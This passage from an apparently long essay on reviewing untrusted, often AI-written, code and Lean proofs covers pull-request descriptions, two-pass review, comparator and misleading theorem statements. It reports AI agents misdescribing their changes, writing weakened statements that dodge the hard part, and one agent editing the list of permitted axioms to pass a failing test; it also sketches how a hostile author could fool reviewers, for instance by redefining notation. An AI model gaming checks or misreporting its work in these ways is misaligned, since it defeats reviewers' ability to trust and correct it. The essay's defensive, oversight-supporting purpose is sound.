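*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) reviews 22 guides to writing descriptions. The guides recommend saying what the change is for, why the project needs it, how the code works and how the author tested it. They also recommend linking to related issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests), saying what kind of feedback the author wants, suggesting an order for reading the files, and adding screenshots where they help.

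The researchers then used a language model to look for six of these elements in about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects. About 55% included a purpose, 55% an explanation of the code and 45% a link to an issue, but only 16% contained a request for a particular kind of feedback and 6% a suggested reading order. They had to leave out the reason for the change because the model was usually wrong when it identified one.

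The odds that a project merged a pull request were 12–20% higher if the description explained the code, and 64–72% higher if it asked for a particular kind of feedback. Most other associations were negligible. These are correlations, and authors who ask for specific feedback may be more careful. A merged change also isn't necessarily correct. Still, an untrusted author could ask for specific feedback too, by adding one sentence.

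Descriptions may also influence where reviewers look. Bouraffa and Zaidman (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, studied the order in which reviewers commented on files in 23,241 pull requests. In 44.6% of them, reviewers departed from the usual alphabetical order. In 17.6% of those, they commented on files in order of similarity to the title and description, most similar first. That is about 8% of all requests, and some of those reviewers may have started with the same files for other reasons. In a large change, though, an author could mention the harmless files prominently and leave out the one with the defect.

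### Four ways to handle them

| Option | What the reviewer loses | What an untrusted author can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the texts | Reasons, stated scope and pointers to risky code | Nothing through these texts |
| Show them after a first judgement | Time, and the pointers during the first reading | Talk the reviewer out of an objection |
| Replace them with a summary of the change | Reasons | Write code that the summariser will misdescribe |
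| Check them claim by claim | Time | Leave things out, or give reasons that nobody can check |

Withholding messages and descriptions gives the most protection but, like stripping comments, removes information about intent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a request lacks a rationale, evidence of testing or an owner. The preparer can spare reviewers some of this work by using other sources. If the description links to an issue that the requester wrote, the preparer can show the reviewer the issue without the description. The preparer should check who wrote the issue, since an untrusted author can open one too.

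A trusted model can summarize what changed, but any reason it gives for the change is a guess. The model should work from the *diff*, the list of lines that the change adds and removes, because the author writes the commit messages as well as the description. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, give another reason to use the diff. In their study of pull requests by AI agents, the length of the commit messages was the best predictor of how well a description matched those messages. They take this as a sign that agents assemble descriptions from individual commits without considering the whole change.

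A fresh summary also removes stylistic differences unrelated to accuracy. According to *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), Cursor's descriptions are mostly plain text and notably polite, GitHub Copilot's contain many blocks of code, and Claude Code's are long and use emojis.

To check a description claim by claim, the preparer splits it into separate statements and looks for evidence for each outside the description:

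| Claim about `token_ok` | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A signed token used to work forever | The old code | True |
| The function accepts only signed tokens at most an hour old | A call with a fresh, unsigned token | False |
| The new tests cover both checks | The tests, which try one good token and one old, unsigned token | Misleading, since no token fails just one check |
| `verify_signature` hasn't changed | The diff | True, but a fresh token no longer has to pass it |
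| The author is unsure about the clock handling | Nowhere | Unknown |

This finds false claims but not omissions. The preparer must therefore also go through each changed part of the code and ask which claim covers it. If the same request also changed who may reset a password, every row of the table could be true, but the reviewer would still need to know about that change.

Many reviewers seem to want this kind of evidence. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* and found that 61.1% ask for more evidence when they believe AI wrote a change. For such changes, 55.2% considered reasoning through critical cases themselves to be enough evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. The researchers recommend that review tools separate generated claims from evidence that a human has validated. These answers are self-reported,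 and reviewers may act differently when they are busy.

### The two-pass review

As with comments, a reviewer can judge the code first and read the author's words afterwards. The review could go like this:

1. The preparer gives the reviewer the requester's requirement and the diff, without the description or the commit messages.
2. The reviewer writes down what the change does, which parts of the program it affects, and any defects.
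3. The reviewer records a verdict, which the tool saves so that nobody can quietly edit it later.
4. The tool reveals the description and the commit messages.
5. The reviewer compares them with the notes, looking for claims without matching code and for code that no claim mentions.
6. The reviewer gives a final verdict. Anyone who withdraws an objection has to point to code, a test result or the requester's words as the reason. The author's assurance isn't enough.

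In the first pass, a reviewer can catch code that breaks the requirement, such as the `or` in `token_ok`, and changes that nobody asked for. In the second, the reviewer can catch work that is described but missing from the code, and changes that the description leaves out. The second pass can also resolve false alarms. A reviewer who objected that `token_ok` rejects future-dated tokens might learn from the description that the company wanted this, and could then ask the company to confirm it.

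The main argument for this order comes from research on *anchoring*, the tendency to form a first estimate and then adjust it too little in light of new information. *First Come First Served* (2022) mentions a field study that observed code reviewers showing both anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) describes a form of confirmation bias in which developers write tests to confirm that code works and never try to make it fail. A reviewer who has just read that `token_ok` accepts only signed tokens might test it only with a signed token. The programmers who thought aloud while judging postconditions also tended to read the prose first and then check the code against it.

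The most relevant experiment supports the two-pass review less than one might expect. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) studied *priming*, in which having just seen something makes related things come to mind more easily. They had 85 developers review code and showed some of them another reviewer's comment pointing out a bug. The code also contained a second bug of the same type and one of a different type. The researchers expected the comment to help people find the second bug and distract them from the one of a different type.

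The comment made no difference for three of the four bugs tested. The exception was a missing check for null (an absent value) in a method's inputs, which reviewers don't normally look for. Reviewers who had seen a comment about one missing check were more likely to find the second, and no more likely to miss the bug of the other type. About 70% of the participants showed the underlying bias in a separate psychological test, but it didn't narrow their search when they reviewed code.

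This suggests that asking a reviewer to "look closely at the clock handling" may do less harm than it seems. It also suggests that the first pass can include colleagues' comments, which can be useful reminders, as long as those colleagues haven't read the description either. But all the comments in the experiment pointed out real bugs. An untrusted author uses the description to tell the reviewer that the code is correct, and the experiment didn't test the effect of false reassurance.

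Reviewers of research grants often write their judgements independently before a decision. Spadini and colleagues trace the argument for this practice to experiments in which group pressure led people to make errors. The same reasoning supports having code reviewers record a verdict before hearing from the code's author, who has more reason than a colleague to push for approval.

In a two-pass review, the first verdict may become an anchor, so that a reviewer who has approved the code skims the description and misses a contradiction. The written comparison in step 5 is partly meant to prevent this. Reviewers also can't use the description to decide where to start. For a large change, the tool could put the files with the most changed lines first, as reviewers did in 20.6% of the non-alphabetical cases that Bouraffa and Zaidman found. Two passes also take longer than one, so an organisation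 might keep them for changes where a wrong approval could do serious harm, such as changes to code that controls who can log in.

### How often AI agents' descriptions match their code

A preparer gains more from checking descriptions when more of them are wrong. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 406, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

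Two of the researchers classified the problems in 432 descriptions that matched the code badly or only partly. Of these descriptions, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had never made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched requests that were accepted took 55.8 hours to merge on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The associations remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

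The study doesn't show that reviewers see through false descriptions, because its detector never compares the meaning of a description with what the code does. It scores each pull request on whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed (30% of the score), whether the change touches the types of file that the description mentions (40%), and whether the wording suits the type of task (30%). A request counts as mismatched if it scores below 0.61. The description of `token_ok` would probably pass, because it has a reasonable length, the change includes the tests it mentions, and it sounds like a description of a new feature.

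Gong and colleagues checked the detector against 600 pull requests that they had labelled by hand. Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the requests it flagged weren't clear mismatches. Its recall was 0.548, so it missed almost half of the clear mismatches in the sample. They counted the missed ones among the "others", which had an 80.0% acceptance rate. If these error rates held for the whole collection, about 550 of its requests, or 2.4%, would be clear mismatches. The real number could be higher, because they chose the sample partly by score and tuned the threshold on labelled data.

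The mismatches that the detector does find are often crude. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Rejecting an empty change doesn't show that a reviewer resisted a deception, since there was nothing to merge. Mismatched requests also received fewer reviews on average than the others (0.42 against 0.74), which doesn't suggest that close reading exposed them.

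Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and projects accepted only 8 of those. For the other four agents combined, the paper's figures imply that projects accepted about 62% of mismatched requests and 82% of their other requests. So projects often accepted requests whose descriptions a simple heuristic can fault, though the code in some of them may have been fine.

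Two other studies from 2026 are more favourable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans. To measure how well the descriptions matched the code, it used models that turn both into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 with one model and 0.83 with another, while the humans' averaged 0.93 and 0.78.

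Pham and Ghaleb found that agents described single commits better than humans did (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68) but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). The pull-request scores measure how similar descriptions are to commit messages, not to code, so an author who repeated the same false claim in the description and the commit messages would score well.

These results are compatible with those of Gong and colleagues. All three studies drew on the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, and most descriptions can be close to their code on average even when a few are badly wrong. But similarity is a poor test of accuracy, because "signed and unexpired" and "signed or unexpired" would probably get almost the same embedding. When Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all requests, and only about 8% of those it flagged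 in the hand-labelled sample were clear mismatches. Ogenrwot and Businge also left out every request that a project had rejected.

None of the three studies looked for descriptions written to get a defect approved. The agents' pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's data date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may make fewer crude mistakes, which would leave reviewers with fewer obvious warning signs.

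### Saying whether AI wrote the code

Some commit messages also say whether the author used AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects how reviewers judge the code. In late 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Each commit message ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code." The page also showed the author's name and job title, either Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior). The researchers assigned the disclosures and job titles at random.

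Disclosing AI help in the message had no detectable effect. Ratings of the author's competence were 0.034 standard deviations lower with the disclosure, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.130 lower to 0.061 higher. But when the author's job title was Principal, reviewers rated the author 0.178 standard deviations more competent and the code itself 0.148 higher. They also considered the same code less secure when it appeared to come from a junior engineer.

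Almost all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code, which may explain why the disclosure didn't bother them. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, and the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the disclosure, and the researchers didn't ask whether they had noticed it. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the paper reports only ratings and comment counts, not how many bugs people found, so the results don't show whether a senior title makes reviewers more likely to approve defective code.

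*Plausible Is Not Enough*, by Rahman and colleagues, describes a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label made no statistically supported difference to how often developers accepted incorrect revisions, but they accepted more of them when the code was more complex. Telling people that AI was involved may even help. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), a small laboratory experiment, developers who knew that a language model had written the code were better at checking and repairing it.

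A preparer who hides the description should therefore also hide the author's job title, at least until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. The reviewer can still see whether AI wrote the code, preferably in a line that the preparer writes, since an untrusted author may lie about it.

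## Checking a formal proof without reading it

A reviewer who only wants to know whether a formal proof is valid doesn't have to read any of it, because a small program checks every step. Proof-carrying code works this way too. In ordinary code review, the reviewer still has to read the code after a preparer hides the author's prose.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. This short Lean file defines a correct, simplified version of `token_ok` and proves something about it:

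```lean
def tokenOk (fresh signed : Bool) : Bool := fresh && signed

theorem unsigned_rejected (fresh : Bool) : tokenOk fresh false = false := by
  -- Try both values of `fresh`.
  cases fresh
  · rfl
  · rfl
```

The line beginning with `def` is a definition. The next line gives the theorem's name and, after the first colon outside the brackets, its statement, which is that the function returns `false` for every unsigned token, fresh or not. Everything after `by` is the proof script, a list of instructions called *tactics*. The tactic `cases` splits the proof into one case for each of the two possible values of `fresh`, and `rfl` proves each equation by computing both sides.

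Tactics build a *proof term*, a complete argument in Lean's core language, and only the kernel decides whether that term proves the theorem. The Lean manual explains that a bug in a tactic therefore can't make Lean as a whole unsound. Adam Mickiewicz University's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* makes the same point about a small teaching system, where only the kernel's check of the original goal counts, however bad the search for a proof was.

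The author's prose doesn't affect the check either. Lean drops the comment before it builds the proof term. The kernel uses the names of lemmas and the labels of intermediate steps only to look up their statements, so calling a lemma `obviously_safe` doesn't help a proof pass. If the definition used `||` ("or") instead of `&&`, the second `rfl` would fail whatever the comment said, because a fresh, unsigned token would give `true`.

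A reviewer who only needs to know whether a proof is valid can ignore all of this text, though somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions. But a Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to add notation and tactics. A hostile author could use them to change what a theorem's text means, or to tamper with the reviewer's computer.

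### Checks for honest mistakes and simple tricks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks of increasing strength. It distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead, and treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

The weakest check is a pair of blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. They guard against unfinished proofs and accidental bugs in tactics. But Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof, and the marks still appear if the theorem depends on a lemma whose proof was replaced with `sorry`.

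The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps. It lists every axiom, or statement accepted without proof, that a theorem depends on:

| Entry in the list | What it means |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | Standard axioms of Lean's logic |
| `sorryAx` | Some part of the proof is missing |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` | The proof relies on the result of running compiled code, which the kernel didn't check |
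| Anything else | Somebody added an axiom |

An extra axiom can be legitimate, for instance when it stands for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But in a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The tool lean4checker reruns the kernel on the proofs that Lean stored on disk. This catches bugs in how Lean passes proofs to the kernel, as well as metaprograms that add a theorem without a kernel check. It can't catch a metaprogram that has already taken over the computer or changed the meaning of the statement.

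### Comparing the proof with a separate statement

Comparator, the strongest of the four, is designed for those attacks. Someone the reviewer trusts writes the statement in a separate file, the *challenge*, with `sorry` where the proof would go. The author supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and a real proof. The preparer also lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, it then takes these steps:

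1. Build each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. Export the results as plain data that can't run.
3. Confirm that each listed theorem has the same statement in both files, and that every definition used in the statement is the same too.
4. Confirm that the proofs use only the allowed axioms.
5. Send the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the preparer wishes, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

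Suppose the author's solution redefined `tokenOk` to reject every token. The text of `unsigned_rejected` would look the same, and the theorem would be true, but it would not apply to the function in the challenge. Comparator would reject the solution at step 3.

Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, described its design in reply to questions from Rute (2025) in *FRO's new verifier*. (FRO is the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean.) He said that users should trust the challenge completely and assume that the solution is "arbitrarily evil". He also reported that checking one recent proof took about 20 seconds on a single processor core.

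The manual says comparator should be necessary only in high-risk situations, such as competitions with large prizes. This seems inconsistent with how it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which is as malicious. Since the check can be this quick, a preparer who receives such a proof may as well run comparator on it. Most of the extra effort will go into writing the challenge.

Comparator still relies on several assumptions. Lean's logic must be sound, at least one of the kernels it runs must be correct, and the sandbox must be secure. The files that the challenge imports must be trustworthy. Nobody should have compiled the solution on the same computer beforehand, because doing so might have altered the challenge. The manual's last assumption is that the challenge contains no human error or "misleading presentation of the theorem statement".

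This last assumption means that prose can influence the reviewer again, since a person has to read the challenge, including its names, notation and docstrings. If the untrusted author wrote the challenge, comparator shows only that the author proved a statement of their own choosing. When Rute suggested extracting challenges automatically from AI-written proofs, Böving called it "an easy trap for correctness". Rute expected many challenges to contain mistakes and many proofs to arrive without a challenge. For a theorem that is easy to state, he suggested that someone restate it independently and use the author's work to prove it.

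A formal proof can pass a checker while people still disagree about the statement it proves. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* interviews Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, about OpenAI's 2026 proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. The proof passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built themselves, but mathematicians were still debating whether it answered the original question.

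Some challenges ask for an answer as well as a proof. For example, a challenge might ask the author to fill in a value for `answer` and prove that a famous conjecture is true exactly when `answer` is. The author should put "true" or "false", but could define `answer` as the conjecture itself and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

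### How far a hostile author could get

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes two kinds of kernel bug: those that an author can exploit only by running a metaprogram alongside the kernel, and those that can still be exploited after the proof is exported. Comparator protects against the first kind. Patrick Hulin found one such bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in Lean 4.32.1 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, 2026).

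A bug of the other kind became public three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report on 28 July. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that until then, a hostile author could have obtained a proof of any statement, true or false, "even when using comparator". Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different bug in nanoda.

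Three more soundness problems followed in September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them using the company's internal models, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes the fixes. Only deliberately constructed input triggers them, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people checking their own work. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of them.

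Running several kernels is still worthwhile. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. This is a good argument when a proof triggers a bug by accident, but a weaker one when an author can look for a separate bug in each kernel. Adding kernels makes that search harder. Lean (2026) describes a public site where anyone can submit a kernel for testing.

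Another approach is to prove that the checker itself is correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a complete checker written in Lean, which makes it possible to prove things about it. It ran 20% to 50% slower than the original checker and could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Users still have to trust the compiler and the hardware.

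That statement concerned the largest test of these tools so far. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled and passed through Lean's kernel, and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Con-leche also confirmed the statements, using an option that does the same job as comparator's step 3. Comparator's full run had not finished when he updated the page. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude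 Code, an Anthropic product, but he published the files and logs so that others could repeat the checks.

Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, so nobody had to accept Alpöge's version of the statement. Few proofs about company software will have such a well-known statement to be checked against.

Two specialists have made a public bet on whether the Lean community could still be fooled. One of them wins $256 for charity if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result, the proof passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who examine it need at least 48 hours to find a flaw in it. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

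Both bettors expect more bugs and more attempts to exploit them. The one betting that it will happen argues that companies train AI systems on Lean proofs, and that such training regularly produces systems that cheat. Rute raised a related concern in 2025, that models trained with a fast but weaker checker would learn to exploit its weaknesses unnoticed. The one betting against it expects exploits to be brittle and to look suspicious when experts inspect the exported proof with different tools, though he admits he has thought less about errors in the statement.

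The bet concerns proofs that experts are already discussing. Experts would be suspicious of a disproof of the Collatz conjecture because it would be sensational, but a false proof that a login function is safe would surprise nobody, and probably no expert would look at it. For proofs that get so little attention, a preparer can save the exported file and run it through newer checkers whenever someone fixes a soundness bug. The export is only data, so this doesn't require running the author's code again.

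### What people lose by not reading

Even a correct verdict leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a proof. They already expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be true, so learning that it is true told them little. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Finding out what is new in Alpöge's proof will take months. Alpöge released no conventional paper and said he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein had published a draft explanation for other mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

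An unread proof is also harder to reuse. Lean can apply any lemma inside it, but people have to know that the lemma exists and what it is useful for, which they usually learn from names and docstrings. When verified software changes, someone has to repair the proof, and without an outline they may not know which part depended on the old behaviour.

Readers who skip a proof also lose a chance to notice that the theorem's statement is wrong. Suppose a theorem appears to establish that a large login system never admits an attacker, but its proof is one line long and contains no reference to signatures. A reader would suspect that the statement is weaker than it looks or that its assumptions contradict each other. Rute lists inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem as one of the simple ways an AI-written proof can look believable when it isn't. Software can partly make up for the lost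 check by reporting how long each proof is, which assumptions it uses, and whether a prover can derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. But a hostile author can pad a short proof, and nobody knows how long the proof of a new result should be.

### Keeping a readable outline

A *structured proof* states its intermediate results openly, with the details of each one nested beneath it. Here is the earlier theorem in that form:

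```lean
theorem unsigned_rejected (fresh : Bool) : tokenOk fresh false = false := by
  have stale_case : tokenOk false false = false := rfl
  have fresh_case : tokenOk true false = false := rfl
  cases fresh
  · exact stale_case
  · exact fresh_case
```

The labels `stale_case` and `fresh_case` are the author's words, but the kernel checks the formulas after them. A preparer can rename the labels `s1` and `s2`, hide the details, and show the reviewer only the formulas. The machine has checked every claim in the resulting outline, although the formulas may still contain definition names that the author chose. An author could also add true but irrelevant steps, so the preparer's tool should show only the steps that the final theorem depends on.

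The outline of a long proof needs several levels. If every part had ten sub-parts, six levels would cover the 175,187 modules of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, and a reader could follow one branch by reading about 60 statements.

Lean users also write *blueprints*, which explain a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A blueprint breaks the argument into definitions and lemmas, links each one to its formal counterpart, and usually includes a diagram of which results depend on which. Teams often write the blueprint first and use it to divide up the work. Unlike a list of formulas, a blueprint can explain why a lemma matters or where an idea came from.

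The software behind a blueprint can track whether Lean has accepted each linked lemma, but it doesn't check whether the English describes that lemma correctly. A blueprint from an untrusted author therefore needs the same treatment as a docstring. The preparer could keep the blueprint's diagram, which a tool can rebuild from the formal proof, and have a trusted model write a new description of each lemma from its formal statement.

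## Reading theorem statements and definitions

Comparator can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in a challenge file, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the right one. The computer scientist Randy Pollack separated these tasks in his essay *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998). A machine can answer the formal question of whether something is a valid proof in a formal system, but somebody has to read the proved formula to answer the informal question of whether it means what people claim.

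A reviewer has to read more than the theorem statement itself. The statement uses definitions, which use other definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. The reviewer can stop at definitions from a library they trust, and can skip lemmas and definitions that appear only inside the proof, since those don't affect what the statement means.

### A true theorem with a misleading name

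In this Lean file, `tokenOk` has its original bug, so it accepts a token that passes either test:

```lean
def tokenOk (fresh signed : Bool) : Bool := fresh || signed

/-- `check` rejects unsigned tokens. -/
def RequiresSignature (check : Bool → Bool → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∃ fresh, check fresh false = false

theorem login_is_secure : RequiresSignature tokenOk := ⟨false, rfl⟩
```

The symbol `∃` means "there exists", so a check satisfies `RequiresSignature` if it rejects at least one kind of unsigned token. The faulty `tokenOk` rejects unsigned tokens that are also stale, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof, but anyone with a fresh, unsigned token can still log in. If the definition used `∀` ("for all") instead, it would mean what its name suggests, and nobody could prove the theorem.

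The theorem's name suggests that a whole login system is secure, but the proof covers only one function in one case. The docstring is harder to call wrong, because "rejects unsigned tokens" could mean some of them or all of them.

Custom notation can hide the same bug more thoroughly. An author could put this line in a file that the theorem's file imports:

```lean
infixl:35 (priority := high) " && " => or
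```

If an author redefines `&&` to mean "or", then `fresh && signed` means "fresh or signed". The author could define `tokenOk` with `&&`, and a reviewer who read only that definition would think it was correct.

In February 2026, Tao warned that subtle errors in a formal statement can let someone prove a claim "on a technicality", especially when an AI system also wrote the statement.

### Mistakes by careful authors

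People make such errors without meaning to mislead. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers, without proofs, by hand over ten months. They reviewed each statement in depth and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them.

The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, even though mathematicians with experience of Lean had already reviewed and passed them. For 7 others, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption without which its theorem was false. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity above by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ is 1 because log 1 is 0. Most of the omissions were this trivial, and experts reading the paper would fill them in without noticing.

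Nobody has reported another error since the release. By 2 October 2026, people had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the statements. These proofs are good evidence that the 40 statements are true, but they don't show that the statements match the papers. Browning and colleagues also mention FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements whose maintainers had merged 511 fixes for incorrect formalisations by the same date.

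Sometimes the original text is ambiguous about what the formal version should be. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can mean several things, and papers don't always specify which. When the team couldn't tell what a paper meant, they asked its authors. A preparer may likewise have to ask whoever requested the software what they meant.

AI systems make many more mistakes when they write research-level statements themselves. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites the ShadowBench benchmark, on which the best agent produced statements that compiled for 61.8% of the theorems. Only 11.2% matched the original in meaning.

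### False statements and weak ones

An error that leaves a theorem statement true but weaker than intended is harder for a reviewer to notice than one that makes it false. The author can't prove a false statement, and that failure is a warning, but the proof of a weaker statement succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, report three errors of the first kind. They and Claude Code wrote about 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory, which studies how well a system trained on a sample will do on new data. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own checks:

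- One put a limit on how fast a *covering number* grows. This is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a set. The statement assumed only that the number was finite for every radius, which allows it to grow arbitrarily fast as the balls shrink.
- One claimed that at least one of two conditions always held, but for some parameter values neither did.
- One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve. This works if the curve only falls, but this curve could also rise.

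Zhang and colleagues report that the agent kept leaving `sorry` in its proofs of these false statements and proposing larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed a counterexample. They introduce these cases as successful proofs, but proving a false statement would require a flaw in Lean. They recommend that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and recheck the statement if a `sorry` persists in its proof.

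This advice doesn't help with weak statements, which leave no `sorry` behind. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, documented several. Their AI agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean to prove part of a famous result about what a checker can learn by questioning two untrusted provers who share quantum entanglement. Early versions of some theorems compiled but avoided the hard part:

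| What the original paper proves | What the early Lean version did |
|---|---|
| There are projectors (a simple kind of quantum operator) close to a given measurement, on the same space | Supplied a trivial projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space, with no requirement that it be close to anything |
| A sum over the edges of a graph equals a certain matrix formula | Defined the sum as the matrix formula, which made the equation true by definition |
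| The main theorem | Took as an input a "bridge package" that already contained the conclusion |

The number of unfinished proofs understated how much work remained on the project. On 29 April 2026, the only explicit `sorry` was in the main theorem, yet 114 of the 283 target statements still weren't fully formalised. When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry`s rose from one to ten.

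Later steps exposed the first error in the table because they needed projectors close to the original measurement. Each lemma is tested this way when another proof uses it. Nothing comes after the final theorem, so a reviewer can't rely on later steps to expose a mistake there.

Lu and colleagues also added automatic checks. One flags an assumption that closely resembles the theorem's conclusion. Another flags names that contain words such as "Bridge", "Package" or "Assumptions", which the agents tended to use for unproved steps. When the researchers ran the name check on old versions of the project, it flagged 63 declarations in the version from 6 May and none in the version from 11 May, the day the check began to block changes. But a name check can't distinguish a repaired statement from a renamed one, and an untrusted author would avoid those words from the start. The checks also need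 protection. One agent edited the list of permitted axioms to make a failing test pass, and an audit caught the edit 14 minutes later.

At the end, one of the original paper's authors compared the main theorem with the published version. This author and the project team then read every definition the theorem depends on, down to Lean's primitives. The team later exported the statement and these definitions to a single file, `Challenge.lean`, which imports only Mathlib, so others can repeat the reading without searching through 337 files.

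Even a faithful statement may differ from the published one. The paper requires a parameter *k* to be at least *md*, while the Lean theorem requires it to be at least 400*md* and greater than zero. The proof doesn't work under the printed condition, so these changes are corrections. A reviewer who finds an extra assumption has to work out whether it repairs the theorem or weakens it.

### Poor definitions inside a proof

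An expert review of another AI-written proof shows why it matters where a definition appears. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes how Claude Code formalised Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. One author, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, spent a week reviewing the code. Definitions were its weakest part, and the reviewer approved of only one of the 62 that the agent had written.

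The other 61 were poor because people would struggle to reuse them. Some were too specific, and others named something that didn't need a name, such as the condition that a number is less than the dimension of a space. They barely improved when the agent revised the code in response to the review.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Ilin and Nugent wrote its statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so that the agent couldn't make the theorem trivially true with definitions of its own. If the agent had written the statement too, the reviewer would have had to check whether each definition in it was correct, as well as whether it was convenient.

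### OpenAI's results of August and October 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an unreleased model. The model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The manuscripts run to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

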